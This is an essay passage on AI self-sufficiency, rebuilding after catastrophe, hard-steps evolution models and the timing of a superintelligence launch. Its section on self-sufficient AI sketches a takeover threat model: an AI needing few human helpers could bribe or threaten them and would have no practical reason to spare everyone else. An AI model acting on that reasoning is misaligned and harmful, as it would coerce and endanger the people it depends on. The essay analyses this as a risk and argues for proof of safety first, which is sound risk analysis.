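In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gives a demanding definition of AI that no longer needs humans. Cotra calls a set of AI systems and their equipment self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died.

Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits on the wafers, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would run short of materials and have to find substitutes. They might also have to protect themselves from their own pollution or from solar storms. Cotra thinks all this would force them to discover science far beyond what people know now. If so, AI that was self-sufficient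 in her sense would continue at least the useful parts of science, even if it did not value the rest.

An AI might be clever enough to do all this and still be unable to keep running without us. If people were still repairing the power stations when they died, the AI might not have enough robots in place to take over before the electricity failed. But it might need much less than today's industry. An AI as capable as a human engineer, running on one chip with a solar panel and two robots, could grow for a while without a power grid if the robots could salvage more chips, panels and parts from abandoned buildings. It would still have to learn to make new chips before the old ones wore out.

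Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that AI will never become self-sufficient.

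They disagree mainly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. People can feel how hard they are gripping something, and human bodies repair themselves and work for decades, while a robot may need a new motor after a week. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundred million or billion robots needed. Similarly, if production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to reach 100 million a year.

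Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

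The discoveries of autumn 2026 support Cotra's view of how fast AI's intellectual abilities are improving. They don't show that anyone can make a cheap robot hand that lasts for years. Lee's experience reporting on driverless cars and delivery robots is more relevant to that question. But Lee accepts that very clever AI might find another way, perhaps with tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do.

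Cotra and Lee agree that AI now depends on a huge number of people, probably tens of millions. Cotra would like someone to count them and track the number as it falls. She thinks AI might one day need only a few thousand people for the odd jobs that robots can't do. Lee doubts it, because those jobs are scattered across the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile. If everybody died, science would end whether AI still needed a few people or millions. But the number matters greatly to living people, because an AI that needed only a thousand helpers might be able to bribe or threaten them, and would have no practical reason to spare the rest of us.

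Self-sustaining AI would safeguard science but could endanger people. While AI depends on us, a single-minded system has a reason to keep us alive, and one that attacks us too early may break down and leave survivors. Someone who cared only about discovery might want developers to make AI independent as soon as possible, in case a pandemic wipes us out, but anyone who cares about existing people has good reason to want proof that AI is safe before it becomes independent.

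### Whether survivors could rebuild

Most catastrophes would leave some people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart, in very different conditions, and don't all depend on modern industry. An AI that wrecked the world's power grids and governments would need another way to kill the people who could manage without them. A permanent collapse is a separate outcome, and it is hard to identify even after it has happened, since a society that is still poor after 300 years may recover after 400.

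They write the chance that a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss as

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that, if it happens, humanity survives, rebuilds enough of civilization and keeps control of its future. If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 90%, the chance of a permanent loss is 1%. It would be a mistake to estimate *Q* by working out the chances of survival and of rebuilding separately and multiplying them, because the same things, such as stores of food, can help with both.

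If 1% of today's population survived, as in Parfit's smaller war, about 80 million people would still have libraries full of science. But they would have lost many skills that no library contains. Lee thought that billions of people might need decades to replace the world's chip-makers, and 80 million people struggling to grow food would surely need much longer. They might still have copies of today's AI models, which could help them recover by teaching them a great deal once they had electricity and a working computer.

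A pause harms science far less than a permanent end. Two catastrophes that killed the same number of people could therefore affect science very differently, depending on whether the survivors kept the knowledge and organization they needed to rebuild.

### Whether another species could take over

If nobody survived, science could restart on Earth only after another species evolved something like our intelligence. It would have roughly a billion years to do so before the brightening sun made complex life impossible, whereas humans took about four billion years to appear.

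The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence arrived on Earth when most of the planet's habitable lifetime had passed. This is a strange coincidence, because evolution and the ageing of the sun are quite different processes. Carter's explanation was that intelligence depends on some very unlikely evolutionary steps. Most planets become uninhabitable before all the steps have happened, and on the few where they do happen in time, the last one usually comes late. If there are *n* such steps, the time left afterwards averages the planet's habitable lifetime divided by *n* + 1. With a lifetime of 5.2 billion years and four steps, that is about one billion years, which fits the Earth well.

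Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of up to four evolutionary steps (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how unlikely those steps were. They allowed for the fact that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where every step had happened. Our existence therefore doesn't show that the steps were likely, just as guests at a party for lottery winners can't tell from their own wins how good the odds were. In the versions with three or four steps, they put more than 99% of the probability on rates so low that a planet like Earth would have less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence while it was habitable.

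That result depends heavily on the researchers' starting assumptions. They allowed the average wait for each step to be as long as ten billion billion years, and the dates can't distinguish a long average wait from a vastly longer one. With three steps, they would have had to rule out average waits above about 40 billion years to find even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving. They consider that limit unreasonable because so little is known about how the steps happened.

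Their figure also doesn't give the odds of intelligence evolving again after us, because other animals already have complex cells and sexual reproduction. Only the last step, the evolution of intelligence, would have to be repeated. If that step is equally likely every year, the odds depend on how long it takes on average.

| Average wait for human-like intelligence | Chance that it evolves within a billion years |
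|---|---|
| 340 million years (roughly the time from the first land vertebrates to us) | 95% |
| 1.2 billion years (the time since the oldest firm evidence of sexual reproduction) | 57% |
| 10 billion years | 10% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.1% |

*The chance is 1 − e^(−1/w), where w is the average wait in billions of years.*

We know that intelligence took this long to evolve once, but we don't know whether we were lucky. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which intelligence could evolve only after vertebrates had moved onto land, faster rates looked more likely, but extremely slow ones remained possible.

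Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that any of the steps was especially unlikely. They suggest each happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it. Animals like us need a lot of oxygen, for example, and the air contained too little for most of the Earth's history. On this view, we evolved late because the planet took a long time to become suitable. They estimate the time remaining at 1.0 to 1.9 billion years.

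They also explain why some steps seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving clear fossils, or the first species to take it may have prevented others from following. People may have done this to their rivals. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread, though whether we drove them out is disputed. Crows use tools and octopuses solve problems, so the beginnings of intelligence are widespread. If we are stopping other species from developing further, our extinction would give them an opportunity.

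Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the older theory. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, they still find it attractive, partly because it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Finding a second, independent origin of life could settle some of the disagreement, because it would show that life can start without an extraordinary fluke. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that evidence of this kind would change their estimates. For now, nobody can give a reliable figure for the chance that another species would replace us.

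How people died would matter too. A disease that affected only humans would leave apes and crows unharmed, whereas the AI in Critch and Tsimerman's last story uses the whole living world as raw material. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* argues, however, that disasters can make unlikely evolutionary steps happen sooner.

Even if a new species developed science, it would probably have to start from scratch. Mills and colleagues think that traces of an industrial civilization from hundreds of millions of years ago might be missing or unrecognizable. If we had proved the Riemann hypothesis, our successors on Earth might never know. Someone who only wants the universe to contain minds that understand it could accept this. But it would not continue the relay race Knutzen describes, because the new species would not be building on our work.

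The dispute also matters for how much science would be lost if we went extinct. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, we may be the only intelligent species in the observable universe, and our extinction could end scientific discovery there. If the steps are easy, other species have probably made many of the same discoveries already. Our extinction would then be a smaller loss of knowledge, though it would be just as bad for us.

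### AI as protection from other dangers

AI could help prevent people from dying before machines can replace them. Critch and Krueger note that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures that protect us from other catastrophes. Binder uses the model discussed earlier to study how long to wait before launching a superintelligence if the aim is for humanity to survive.

Let *b* be the background risk of extinction and *p*(*t*) the transition risk if people launch AI after *t* years. A successful launch ends the background risk. Humanity's chance of surviving both dangers is then

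*e*^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Waiting makes the launch safer but exposes people to the background risk for longer. They should therefore wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch, 1 − *p*, is greater than the yearly background risk, *b*, and launch when that growth rate falls to *b*.

Suppose that the transition risk is 20% now and falls at a rate of 10% a year, so that *p*(*t*) = 0.2*e*^(−0.1*t*). The chance of a safe launch is 80% today and 81.9% in a year, a proportional gain of about 2.4%. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, waiting is clearly worthwhile. The gain equals the background risk when

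0.1*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b*, so *p* = *b* / (*b* + 0.1)

With *b* at 0.002, people should launch when *p* reaches about 2%, which takes 23 years.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 34 years | 0.7% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 23 years | 2% | 94% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2.5% or more | None | 20% | 80% |

*Results of Binder's model for a transition risk that starts at 20%.*

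The first row roughly matches Ord's estimates, which imply about a one in fifteen chance per century of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Overestimating or underestimating the background risk can lower humanity's chance of survival. If the risk is really 1% and people wait 23 years, the chance of survival is 78%, slightly lower than if they had launched immediately. If the risk is 0.2% and they launch after only 8 years, the chance is 90% instead of 94%.

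*Differential technological development* describes an earlier attempt to compare the same dangers, using a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes. On a simple reading of their answers, developing advanced AI sooner could easily have reduced the total risk. But people can lower the background risk without launching a superintelligence, for example by using existing AI to develop vaccines. If such work cut the background risk from 1% to 0.2% a year, the best wait before launching one would rise from 8 years to 23, and humanity's chance of survival would rise from 84% to 94%.

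The model assumes that the background risk never falls by itself. Extinction is then certain eventually, so people should at some point launch even a very dangerous AI if it can't be made any safer. Someone who expects humanity to become much safer in other ways, perhaps by settling other planets, can reject that conclusion. The model also leaves out people who die of disease and old age during the wait. The timing model in Bostrom (2026) includes them, which is one reason its optimal delays are often shorter.

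Binder warns that sharing safety research could backfire. Suppose a government sees a 1% yearly chance that its enemies will destroy it, while the background risk to humanity is only 0.2%. The government would launch AI once the transition risk fell to 9%, but humanity should wait until the risk falls to 2%. If a careful developer published a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 5%, the government might launch at once, before the developer could make AI safer.

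With one change, the same model shows what someone who cared only about science would do. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI that killed everyone would be self-sustaining and carry on all the research people would have done. A launch then poses only half as much risk to science as to people. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait falls from eight years to one, when the launch still has an 18% chance of killing everyone. If AI became self-sustaining before anyone launched a superintelligence, the reason for hurrying would disappear, because a pandemic that killed everyone would no longer end science, although people would still need protection from it.
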